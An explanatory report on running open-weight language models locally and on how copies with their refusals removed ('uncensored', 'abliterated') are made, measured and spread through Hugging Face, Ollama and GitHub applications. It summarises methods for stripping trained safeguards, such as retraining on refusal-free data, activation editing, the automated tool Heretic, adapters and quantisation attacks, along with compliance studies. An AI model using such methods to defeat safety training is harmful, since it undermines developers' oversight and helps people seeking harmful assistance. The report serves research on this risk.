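# Local inference tools and the spread of open-weight models with their safeguards removed

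## Open weights, trained refusals and running a model at home

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model as an online service. Others publish the weights as files, and these models are called open-weight models. Anyone with a capable enough computer can alter and run an open-weight model without asking the developer. Some people make copies that no longer refuse harmful requests, and these copies run on the same home software as the originals.

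People often call open-weight models open-source, although many developers publish little beyond the weights. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who builds and uses open language models, treat "open-weight" as the more precise term because it covers any model with downloadable weights, regardless of its licence or how much else the developer discloses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones, while Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates of 6 to 12 months.

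### Safeguards that stay with the operator and safeguards in the file

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. The interface may be a chatbot or an API, a connection through which other programs send requests. Either way, every request passes through the operator's machines, so the operator can control use at several points. The operator can require an account and check who holds it. Filters can screen the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The operator can also use logs to detect misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, then ban the account.

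The operator can also withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. The company could stop offering the download, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that nobody can recall the weights of an open-weight model after its release.

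Developers sometimes publish a content filter alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want to build a safe product on the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protection that OpenAI builds into its online services.

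Two safeguards are built into the weights, so they come with the downloaded file. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A common form starts from human judgements about which of several answers is better. The developer can train a second model on those judgements to score answers, then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, or can adjust the language model on the judgements directly. Both methods change the weights until the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. The other is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model learns less of it.

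OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. It also filtered the training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model, reports that the company cut several biology datasets by about half.

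Refusal training stores a model's tendency to refuse in the same weights that hold its grammar and arithmetic, so there is no separate part to lock. Anyone who has the file can change those weights, either with more training or by editing them directly. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make the work onerous. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it released gpt-oss, noting that determined attackers could train past the refusals and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Filtering the training data creates a different obstacle. Removing refusals exposes only what the model already learned, so a person who wants the missing knowledge has to find it and train it back in.

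### What an inference engine does

A file of weights can't produce answers without an inference engine, the program that loads the file and runs the model. The engine does this in a few steps.

The engine first reads a description of the model's structure (how many layers it has and how large each one is), then makes the weights available in the computer's memory. Many engines use memory mapping, in which the operating system treats the file on disk as if it were already in memory and fetches each part when the program needs it. When the user types a prompt, the engine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. OpenAI's list for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. The engine also adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, in the layout the developer used in training.

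Next the engine passes the prompt through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and sends the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token on the list. The engine picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit.

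An inference engine processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, ran a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) on a server without a graphics card and measured about 80 tokens a second for the prompt and fewer than 3 a second for the answer. The engine can process many prompt tokens together, but it has to go through the weights again for each new token it generates, so the speed at which memory delivers the weights often limits how fast it can generate text.

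No step in this loop checks what the text is about. When a model refuses, the engine is picking likely tokens as usual, and those tokens spell out a refusal. An altered copy of the model has the same layers in the same sizes, with somewhat different weights, so the engine runs it in exactly the same way. A programmer could add a content check to an engine, but a user could remove it or choose another engine.

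### llama.cpp, GGUF, Ollama and LM Studio

When Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023, its software was written for NVIDIA graphics hardware. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, an inference engine with the stated goal of running LLaMA on a MacBook with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. Gerganov described it in his notes as "hacked in an evening". *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) credits llama.cpp with starting the movement to run models locally. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA working on a laptop one night in March 2023 and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning.

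File formats were the next difficulty. Developers usually build models in research software such as PyTorch, and the result must then be converted for a home engine. In August 2023 the llama.cpp project introduced GGUF, which PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats, describes as a single self-contained file for weights, metadata and tokeniser data (the list that turns text into numbers). Under the format's specification, from the ggml project on which llama.cpp is built, the file should hold everything an engine needs. One person can therefore convert a model for everyone else to download. People who do this regularly are repackagers, and the specification has an optional field for the name of whoever compressed the file. The required general fields are the model's architecture, the version of the compression format and the alignment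 of the data. Author and licence are optional, and an engine can run a file that names neither.

Ollama hid most of these details. In July 2023 it had a Mac installer and a chat in the terminal, and it downloaded Meta's Llama 2 from Ollama's own registry with no account or waiting list (Willison, 2023). A preview version for Windows followed in February 2024, and support for AMD graphics cards in March (Ollama, 2026). People still had to type commands until 30 July 2025, when Ollama released a desktop app for downloading models and chatting with them (Ollama, 2025). Willison (2025) called an interface the one missing feature, since a command line is not much use to most people. Since September 2025 Ollama has also offered models that run on remote servers, so using it does not always mean running a model at home.

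LM Studio, launched in May 2023, is a desktop app built around a graphical interface. Clayton writes for NVIDIA, in *LM Studio Accelerates LLM Performance With NVIDIA GeForce RTX GPUs*, that the app uses llama.cpp, works entirely offline and can serve other programs on the same machine in place of an online service. It was free for personal use from the start, but companies needed a separate licence until July 2025, when LM Studio dropped the requirement after finding that some teams avoided the app because of it (LM Studio, 2025).

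The files come from two kinds of service. A hub is a website where people publish and download models, and Lambert and Brand describe Hugging Face as the main one. It holds the developers' originals alongside versions that other people have retrained, converted or compressed. A registry is a catalogue inside an inference tool. The user gives a model's name, and the tool downloads a suitable file and runs it. The two overlap, because a user can also download a GGUF file from a hub and load it into Ollama. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) describes a release that made more of these files work by running them through llama.cpp. Gerganov's team, which makes llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

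### Fitting a model into memory

Memory limits which models a person can run at home. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 8 billion × 2 bytes, or 16 GB, for its weights alone. Many laptops do not have that much to spare. Stored at 4 bits each, or half a byte, the same weights need 4 GB.

The difference between the two figures comes from quantisation, a form of compression. In a simple 4-bit scheme like those llama.cpp uses, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and chooses one scale, *s*, for each block. It replaces each weight with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7, and the engine later computes with *s* × *q*. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0437 becomes 4, and the engine treats it as 0.04. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the variance of these rounding errors. Small blocks limit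 the effect of an unusually large weight, which coarsens the scale for only the 31 others in its block.

Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and some sensitive parts of the model stay at higher precision, so in practice a 4-bit file for an 8-billion-parameter model is nearly 5 GB. The engine also needs memory for its intermediate results on the text so far, and this grows with the length of the conversation or document.

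Kurt measured the loss of quality by making 13 quantised versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and testing each on the same five tests of arithmetic, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows the 16-bit original and four of the versions, with file sizes calculated from Kurt's percentages.

| Bits per weight (nominal) | File size | Average of five tests | Arithmetic test |
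|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| 8 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 5 (medium variant) | 5.7 GB | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| 4 (medium variant) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| 3 (smallest variant) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Quantising the model to 4 bits shrinks the file by about 70% and barely changes the average score. Scores drop more noticeably at 3 bits, mostly in multi-step arithmetic, where the smallest version loses more than 9 points, compared with less than 1 on common sense. A few 5-bit versions score higher than the original on average, which Kurt says may be noise in the tests. These figures come from one model of one size, and none of the five tests measures refusals, so they don't show whether quantisation by itself makes a model more or less likely to answer a harmful request.

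The same arithmetic applies to larger models. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion parameters and would need about 42 GB at 16 bits, but OpenAI published it with most of its weights at 4.25 bits, so it runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. The larger version, with 116.8 billion parameters, fits on a single 80 GB data-centre graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need some 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, far more than home hardware can hold. If a computer's graphics card has too little memory, the engine can keep part of the model in ordinary memory and run it more slowly (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*). In Lambert and Brand's data, about three quarters of downloads are of models with under 10 billion parameters, smaller than any of these.

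A mid-sized model can run fast enough on a personal computer for daily work. In April 2026, Willison ran a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with llama.cpp, and it generated 4,444 tokens, or several pages of text, in just under three minutes.

### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the reason the makers of these tools give most often for using them. A prompt that never leaves the machine cannot end up in a provider's logs, which matters to a clinic with patient records or a law firm with a client's papers. LM Studio's developers say the app is based on a belief in complete privacy and independence from any outside party. Cost is another reason, since the owner of a suitable computer pays for electricity but no fee per request. OpenAI cites both privacy and cost in its case for open models in global health.

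*Guardrails Under Test*, which warns strongly about the risks of open weights, gives further reasons for organisations to choose them, including regulatory compliance, control and sovereignty. It notes that open weights let states and institutions that will never build a frontier laboratory run capable systems under their own law. Control also matters in everyday use, because a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, works without an internet connection, and can be trained further on the owner's own documents.

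Researchers need the weights for work that an online service rarely permits, such as examining a model's internal signals or repeating an experiment years later on the same model. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Safety testing also depends on access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute observes that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot assess what the model would do after someone has modified it.

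## What counts as a safety-removed model

A safety-removed model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has deliberately altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Producers, the people who make such copies, usually call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". Some models with these labels still refuse some requests, and some researchers have counted unaltered models as uncensored. Any estimate of how many safety-removed models exist therefore depends on the definition used.

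A copy has to pass three tests:

1. Someone changed the model on purpose, either its weights or the calculation that the inference engine does with them.
2. The purpose of the change was to stop the model refusing.
3. The effect persists in the files that people pass on, so that anyone who downloads them gets a model that refuses less than it otherwise would.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report on the people who make and repackage these models, uses nearly the same definition. It covers techniques that intentionally remove trained refusals, and it excludes external filters.

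A jailbreak does not count because its effect does not persist. It changes only the prompt, not the weights, so the next user starts with a model that still refuses, and a company that runs the model as an online service can learn to block the prompt. A safety-removed model complies with plain requests. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of altered models on Hugging Face, points out that the usual defences against jailbreaks, such as screening prompts, do not work against such a model.

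Producers mostly remove safeguards in two ways. In retraining, they train the model further on examples of answering requests instead of refusing them. In activation editing, they find the pattern of internal signals that accompanies refusals and change the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Strictly, "abliterated" describes models altered by activation editing, though some writers use it for any model with its safeguards removed. Some producers use both methods, or merge an altered model with others by combining their weights.

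### Hard cases

Developers first train a language model to continue text, and only later train it to chat and to refuse harmful requests. Some publish the result of the first stage, called a base model. A base model may answer a harmful request because it was never trained to refuse, but it is not a safety-removed model, because nobody has removed safeguards from it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counts models without safeguards as uncensored, so it includes base models. The most downloaded model on its list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral released without any moderation mechanism.

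A chat model is harder to classify when its producer trained it from a base model on conversations with the refusals deleted. Lin and colleagues describe a model made this way from Mistral-7B-v0.1. The base model had no refusals to remove, but the producer deliberately kept the chat model from learning any, and everyone who downloads the model gets the result of that choice. It passes the three tests, and 10a Labs also treats training on refusal-free data as a form of uncensoring.

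Many people retrain models to play characters or write erotic fiction, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. A role-play model counts as safety-removed only if its maker set out to remove refusals or started from a copy that already lacked them. A model's name is not a reliable way to tell. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for a list of words that included "roleplay", so the resulting count includes models whose makers may have had no interest in removing refusals. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored by their broad definition. It classified about 74% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

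**An unchanged model with a permissive system prompt** is jailbroken, but it does not count as safety-removed. The system prompt is text that the engine places ahead of the conversation, and a user can fill it with instructions to answer everything. However well this works, the weights are still trained to refuse, and the refusals return when someone deletes the text. The same is true when a repackager ships the text with an ordinary model, although a user who never looks at the system prompt may not notice the difference.

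The rounding in quantisation can weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six small models with their originals. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were made with the quantisation methods AWQ and GPTQ, and the other two were llama.cpp files at 2 and 3 bits. llama.cpp's medium 4-bit variant changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model.

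Quantizing a model to 4 bits can shift its safety behaviour in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One 4-bit copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. A 4-bit copy of a Qwen model was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the opening words (24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0%, according to an automated judge). The third model showed no significant change.

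Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors moved the models by a few points in either direction, but hardly at all on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the effect. The outcome therefore depends on how each weight was rounded, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. llama.cpp's medium 4-bit variant shifted neither the Llama nor the Qwen model.

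These copies are not safety-removed models, even if a few would look like one in a test, because nobody was trying to stop them refusing. However, Kaya cites research in which attackers prepared a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation. If the bad behaviour is a loss of refusals, the removal is deliberate and the quantised copy counts as a safety-removed model.

An ordinary compressed copy of a safety-removed model also counts as a safety-removed model. The repackager may have only shrunk the file, but the copy still lacks the safeguards the producer removed. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a sample of compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests, and the models they came from answered 72%. 10a Labs counts altered originals and repackaged copies separately, which avoids counting one removal several times.

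A producer can publish the change without the model by releasing an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the engine adds to a model's weights when it loads them. The original model file is unchanged and still refuses when the user runs it alone, but with the adapter loaded, the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. The combination counts as a safety-removed model because the removal persists in the adapter, which is what people pass on. A survey that looks only for full copies of models would miss it.

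An image generator with its content filter switched off is not a safety-removed model, though its pictures may be very harmful. Some generators come with a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks sexual or violent ones. Switching it off changes no weights and removes no trained refusal. The same is true of leaving out the content filter that a developer publishes alongside a language model. Sokhansanj excludes image generators for a different reason: people alter and distribute them differently from language models.

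### How often altered models comply

Defining these models by what their producers did gives little information about how they behave afterwards. Sokhansanj measured their behaviour by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. He used a script to select the altered models from Hugging Face, favouring large, recent models from different families that would still run on high-end home hardware.

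DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The study avoided standard test sets in case producers had used them in training. All but three of the requests made no attempt at a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified the answers. A partial answer counted as compliance, while a refusal, an error or a nonsensical reply did not. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand to check GPT-5's labels, and the two sets matched on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

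The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. The gap was especially wide for harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, where average compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%. It was narrowest for requests for biased content. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth of the 25 for compliance. The most compliant model was a merge. Only 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense, so the alterations had not broken the models.

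The 61-point gap is large, but it is only a rough measure of the effect of removing safeguards. The five unaltered models are the originals of only some of the 20, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the models. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, already complied with 39% of the requests. The requests also vary a lot in seriousness. Some were included because they conflict with Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which many readers would not call harmful.

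Lin and colleagues compared altered models with the originals, using 55 requests spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm and sampling 12 models for each method of alteration. Compliance rose from 12.5% to 68.0% with activation editing and from 20.6% to 77.6% with retraining. Their measure was cruder because it counted any reply without one of 227 stock refusal phrases as compliance, even a rambling one. Still, the increases are close to the one Sokhansanj found with different requests and scoring.

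The highest compliance rates come from a smaller test, a pilot reported in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The London-based non-profit sent 27 models single requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were altered builds, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The pilot covered almost 2,500 graded answers, or roughly 90 per model, but two builds are too few to represent all the others in circulation.

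It makes more sense to compare an altered copy with its own original on the same requests than to set a compliance rate that every safety-removed model must reach. A developer may release a model that already refuses little, someone altering a model may do a poor job of removing its safeguards, and the rate changes with the requests. If the copy's refusals have not weakened, the removal failed and the copy is not a safety-removed model, whatever it is called.

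### Willing answers and correct answers

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so the altered copy makes the same mistakes as the original. It also makes mistakes on subjects where the original would have declined to answer. A user who lacks the knowledge to work without the model may also be unable to spot its errors.

The compliance tests don't establish whether a model's answers would work. Sokhansanj recorded only whether a model answered. Lin and colleagues had two other language models rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4 while the censored ones stayed below 2. But a reply can be rated on what it offers to do without establishing that its instructions are correct. Tech Against Terrorism makes a related point about its own subject, writing that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" because the severity of the help matters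 more than how often a model declines.

Sokhansanj mentions a research team that developed ransomware as a demonstration. An uncensored model produced only basic malware, and the team then used a more capable model, with its safeguards in place, to improve that malware.

Removal leaves most of the original model's ability intact. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured 42 models after activation editing, and their average scores on capability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests fell significantly in 41 of the 42. The exception was a Gemma 4 model on which the edit had failed. An altered copy will thus readily answer requests the original refused, about as well as the original answers on other subjects, so copies of weak models will often answer badly.

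Needless refusals are one reason people want these models for legitimate work. Criminal courts handle descriptions of violence and abuse every day, so a model that refuses such material is of little use there. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tried activation editing as a remedy. Needless refusals on a standard test fell to zero, and the share of summaries that a check flagged as sanitised fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. A manual inspection found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence.

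The edit made the model more useful to a court and changed its scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and following instructions by at most one point. However, its truthfulness score fell by 7.1 points, and its compliance with harmful requests, including requests for help with crimes, rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### Side effects on ordinary decisions

Producers often say that activation editing removes a model's refusals and leaves everything else unchanged. Capability scores give that claim some support, but they measure what a model can do, not how it tends to decide. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes in a task that gave models nothing to refuse. The models played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall over the coming week.

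Fafuła compared two original models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with an altered copy of each, both made by the same producer. All four models received identical briefs on 60 companies over 18 weeks and made each decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The originals never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so the alteration had no refusals to remove, and any difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect.

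The altered Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen the difference was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had written down a prediction of this shift before collecting the data. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both models in each pair bet on the same market and the gap also appeared in the weeks when prices fell.

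The effect on stated confidence was less uniform. On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered Qwen model rated its confidence 0.109 higher than the original did, and the altered Gemma model rated its confidence 0.008 lower. In both families, the altered copy used fewer words of doubt when it had to criticise its own decision. This result is more tentative because Fafuła finalised the list of such words only after the run. The altered models had a different inclination from the originals, but none of the four models showed any skill at picking shares.

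The altered Gemma model in the experiment also came with an outdated chat template, which sets how an engine arranges instructions and messages. This difference had nothing to do with refusals, but it garbled the instructions in the first run. Fafuła discarded those results and repeated the run with the original model's template. Someone who downloads such a copy and finds that it behaves oddly could easily blame the removal of refusals when the template is at fault.

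Fafuła lists several limits, including a single producer, a single task in Polish and a single assigned role. Fafuła also did not compare the edits with random changes of the same size, as Kaya did for rounding errors. The extra optimism might therefore come from removing refusals in particular, or many changes of that size might cause it. Either way, good benchmark scores for the original do not show that an altered copy will make the same decisions, even in work unrelated to any harmful subject.

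## How safety-removed models spread

A safety-removed model usually passes through several people before anyone uses it. A producer removes the safeguards from a developer's model and uploads the result to a hub. A repackager, who often doesn't know the producer, then compresses it to run on home computers. Some of these copies also end up in a registry such as Ollama's, and programmers build chatbots and other applications around them. An application's users may never learn which model it runs on.

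10a Labs traced this chain using public pages on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Its data cover January 2024 to early March 2026 and exclude other hubs, private repositories and files people pass to each other directly.

### How 10a Labs counted the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest a model's safeguards have been removed and 12 more that suggest this only in some contexts, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also collected every repository (a page that holds one upload) from 15 producers it already knew to be prolific. The searches turned up 17,727 candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them into five classes.

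| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards or adding harmful content | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

GPT-5 classified the repositories in a single pass, and nobody checked the results against a sample sorted by hand. 10a Labs therefore can't give the precision (the share of repositories in a class that belong there) or the recall (the share of those belonging there that GPT-5 found). GPT-5 could have wrongly included repositories or missed them, because a repository's name and labels don't reliably show whether someone removed a model's safeguards. The search also covered the 15 known producers more thoroughly than anyone else, which probably makes production look more concentrated than it is.

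Two other studies found similar totals. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 models on Hugging Face to the models and datasets they came from, then used a small labelled set to infer which of the rest lacked safeguards. They counted 11,598, including some base models. 10a Labs cites a count of 8,608 from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The three counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they can't confirm one another's exact figures. Together, they are fairly strong evidence that Hugging Face has held many thousands of these repositories, most of them probably copies.

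### Producers and repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of safety-removed models and at least 1,011 repackagers. Only 24% of the producers also repackage models. Repackagers take the models they want from the producers' public pages, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

About 61% of producers published only one altered model, while 22 producers, roughly 2% of the total, made 31% of the originals. Producers also use different methods. One has retrained models on data without refusals since January 2024, while another used an automated tool to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

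The study's average of 2.4 copies per original comes from dividing 8,164 copies by 3,471 originals, but one producer's models were copied far more often than the rest. Other people made about 1,800 copies of this producer's 192 originals, or roughly 9 each. The remaining 3,279 originals have about 6,360 copies, or roughly 2 each. This producer's models make up under 6% of the originals but are the source of about 22% of the copies.

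Even the lower figure is only an average. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals have no copies, and with a spread this uneven there may be many. The ratio also compares two totals without tracing each copy to its source, so some copies may come from merges or from originals that had disappeared before the search. 10a Labs counted repositories, not distinct sets of weights, so a repackager who uploads the same model in two formats may add two copies.

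Repackaging is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest made 36%. That account runs a partly automated service with a public request page, where people have opened about 3,000 discussions. Users can ask there for an altered model in a smaller format. The second account, with 11% of the copies, selected models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and its uploads are no longer on the hub. The third made 4%, and its owner claims to belong to the team behind the first, so the three accounts may be two operations.

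It is harder to tell how far these accounts specialise in altered models. 10a Labs reports that altered models make up 80%, 74% and 6% of the three accounts' output. The 6% doesn't match the study's other figures, which show that the third account made 364 copies of altered models and holds more than 26,000 models in all, or about 1.4%. The totals used to calculate the other two percentages may be similarly unclear. The third account seems to convert models of every kind in bulk, including altered ones.

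Ordinary models spread in the same way. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. They found that people who compress, retrain or repackage other developers' models had become a new layer between developers and users, and that the use of quantisation had grown fivefold. Among models created in the last year of their data, a community account for LM Studio drew 16.4% of downloads, more than any model developer. Producers of safety-removed models upload to this existing distribution system, and its automated services will convert an altered model as readily as any other.

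Copies also move between websites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, many of which import models from Hugging Face to fill their own catalogues. Once several accounts and sites hold a copy, users no longer depend on the producer's page to get the model.

### What automated removal changed

Until late 2025, anyone removing a language model's safeguards had to understand how the model works internally and be able to write programs to alter it. Heretic, a free tool that appeared on GitHub that autumn, automates the process. Financial Times reporters used it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, their article as republished by The Irish Times in 2026. Heretic's developer told the reporters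 that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

10a Labs found no originals made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months up to October, and about 338 a month, nearly four times as many, over the next four and a half months. The table splits this output between Heretic and everything else. The last row assumes that Heretic's 54% share of new originals in the first quarter of 2026 held for the whole period.

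| Period | Originals per month | Made with Heretic | Other or unknown method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to October 2025 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| November 2025 | 238 | 132 | 106 |
| November 2025 to early March 2026 | 338 | about 183 | about 155 |

Heretic's output alone therefore does not account for the increase. Without it, production would still appear to have risen by about three quarters, from 89 to about 155 originals a month.

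Part of that rise may come from incomplete labels. The public descriptions of 21% of the originals don't identify a technique, and another 17% mention activation editing without naming a tool. These two groups total about 1,300 models over the whole period. The apparent rise in other production is only about 300 models, so unlabelled Heretic output could account for the whole rise.

The starting figure of 89 also needs care because it is an average over almost two years. If output was already climbing during 2025, it would have been above 89 by October, and the later increase would be smaller than it looks. Deletions could also exaggerate the growth. 10a Labs dated each repository by when it was published, but it could only find repositories that still existed when it searched, and models from 2024 had had more time to disappear. Neither problem is likely to produce a fourfold rise that begins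 in the month when a new tool appears.

Producers also had more models to alter as developers released new families. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, after which their share stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of them came from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, since several of the most prolific producers still work mainly on Western ones. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which home computers can run.

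Heretic seems to have brought in new producers and raised the output of existing ones. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 in those few months. Heretic's users have published 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who retrain models on data without refusals. Only 48.7% of Heretic's users have published just one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people using retraining methods, even though Heretic's users have had much less time to publish a second.

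Later figures suggest that the growth continued. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, says that more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face have the "abliterated" label, up from about 600 in 2024. That month Heretic's developer told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with the tool. The data from 10a Labs imply only about 800 by early March, and two more months at the same pace would add around 400. The difference is probably because the developer also counted copies, the keyword search missed many models, or output had sped up again.

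The developer told NPR that AI models are tools like search engines, and that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. Many people who produce these models may not be motivated by that view. The tool has reduced the work to a few minutes for someone who only wants a model to stop refusing, and lack of skill no longer stops many people.

### From the registry to an application

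An altered model on a hub is of limited use to people who don't run models themselves, but programmers can reach these people by building applications that use the model. 10a Labs looked for such applications on GitHub by searching for the names of altered models, descriptive phrases and topic tags. The search returned 44,705 candidates. After sorting, 1,643 repositories remained that build in a safety-removed model, use one by default or recommend one. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such open-source applications on GitHub. They also examined 188 web-based AI applications listed in seven online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models.

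General chatbots make up 37% of the applications that 10a Labs found. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each, and most of the rest are for role-play, erotic stories or programming. About 110 of the repositories mention Telegram, the messaging service, where programmers can offer an altered model as a chat account that people can use without an inference engine or a powerful computer. Many of the projects are small. The 1,643 repositories have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about 7 each (a star is a bookmark from another GitHub user).

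Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easily a programmer can get a model running than on how many altered models exist. It links the timing to Ollama becoming more mature. The introductory notes of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

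The models programmers chose give this conclusion some support. A single long-running family of altered models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's listing in Ollama's registry, which lets programmers add the model to an application by name. The producer whose originals led to 1,800 copies supplies the models for only 109 applications, under 7%. If the number of copies determined which models programmers used, that producer's models should appear far more often.

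But the ranking changes when popularity is measured by stars. Those 109 applications have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total and more than the applications of any other identified source. Although the easiest model to fetch appears in the most projects, the most popular projects often use a different one.

The argument from timing is weaker. Applications were already growing before the surge in production after October 2025, so the surge didn't start that growth, but this doesn't establish that the growth came from Ollama. 10a Labs does not measure the registry's "maturation" or tie it to a date, and Ollama had offered downloads by name since 2023. The desktop app Ollama released in July 2025 was of little use to programmers.

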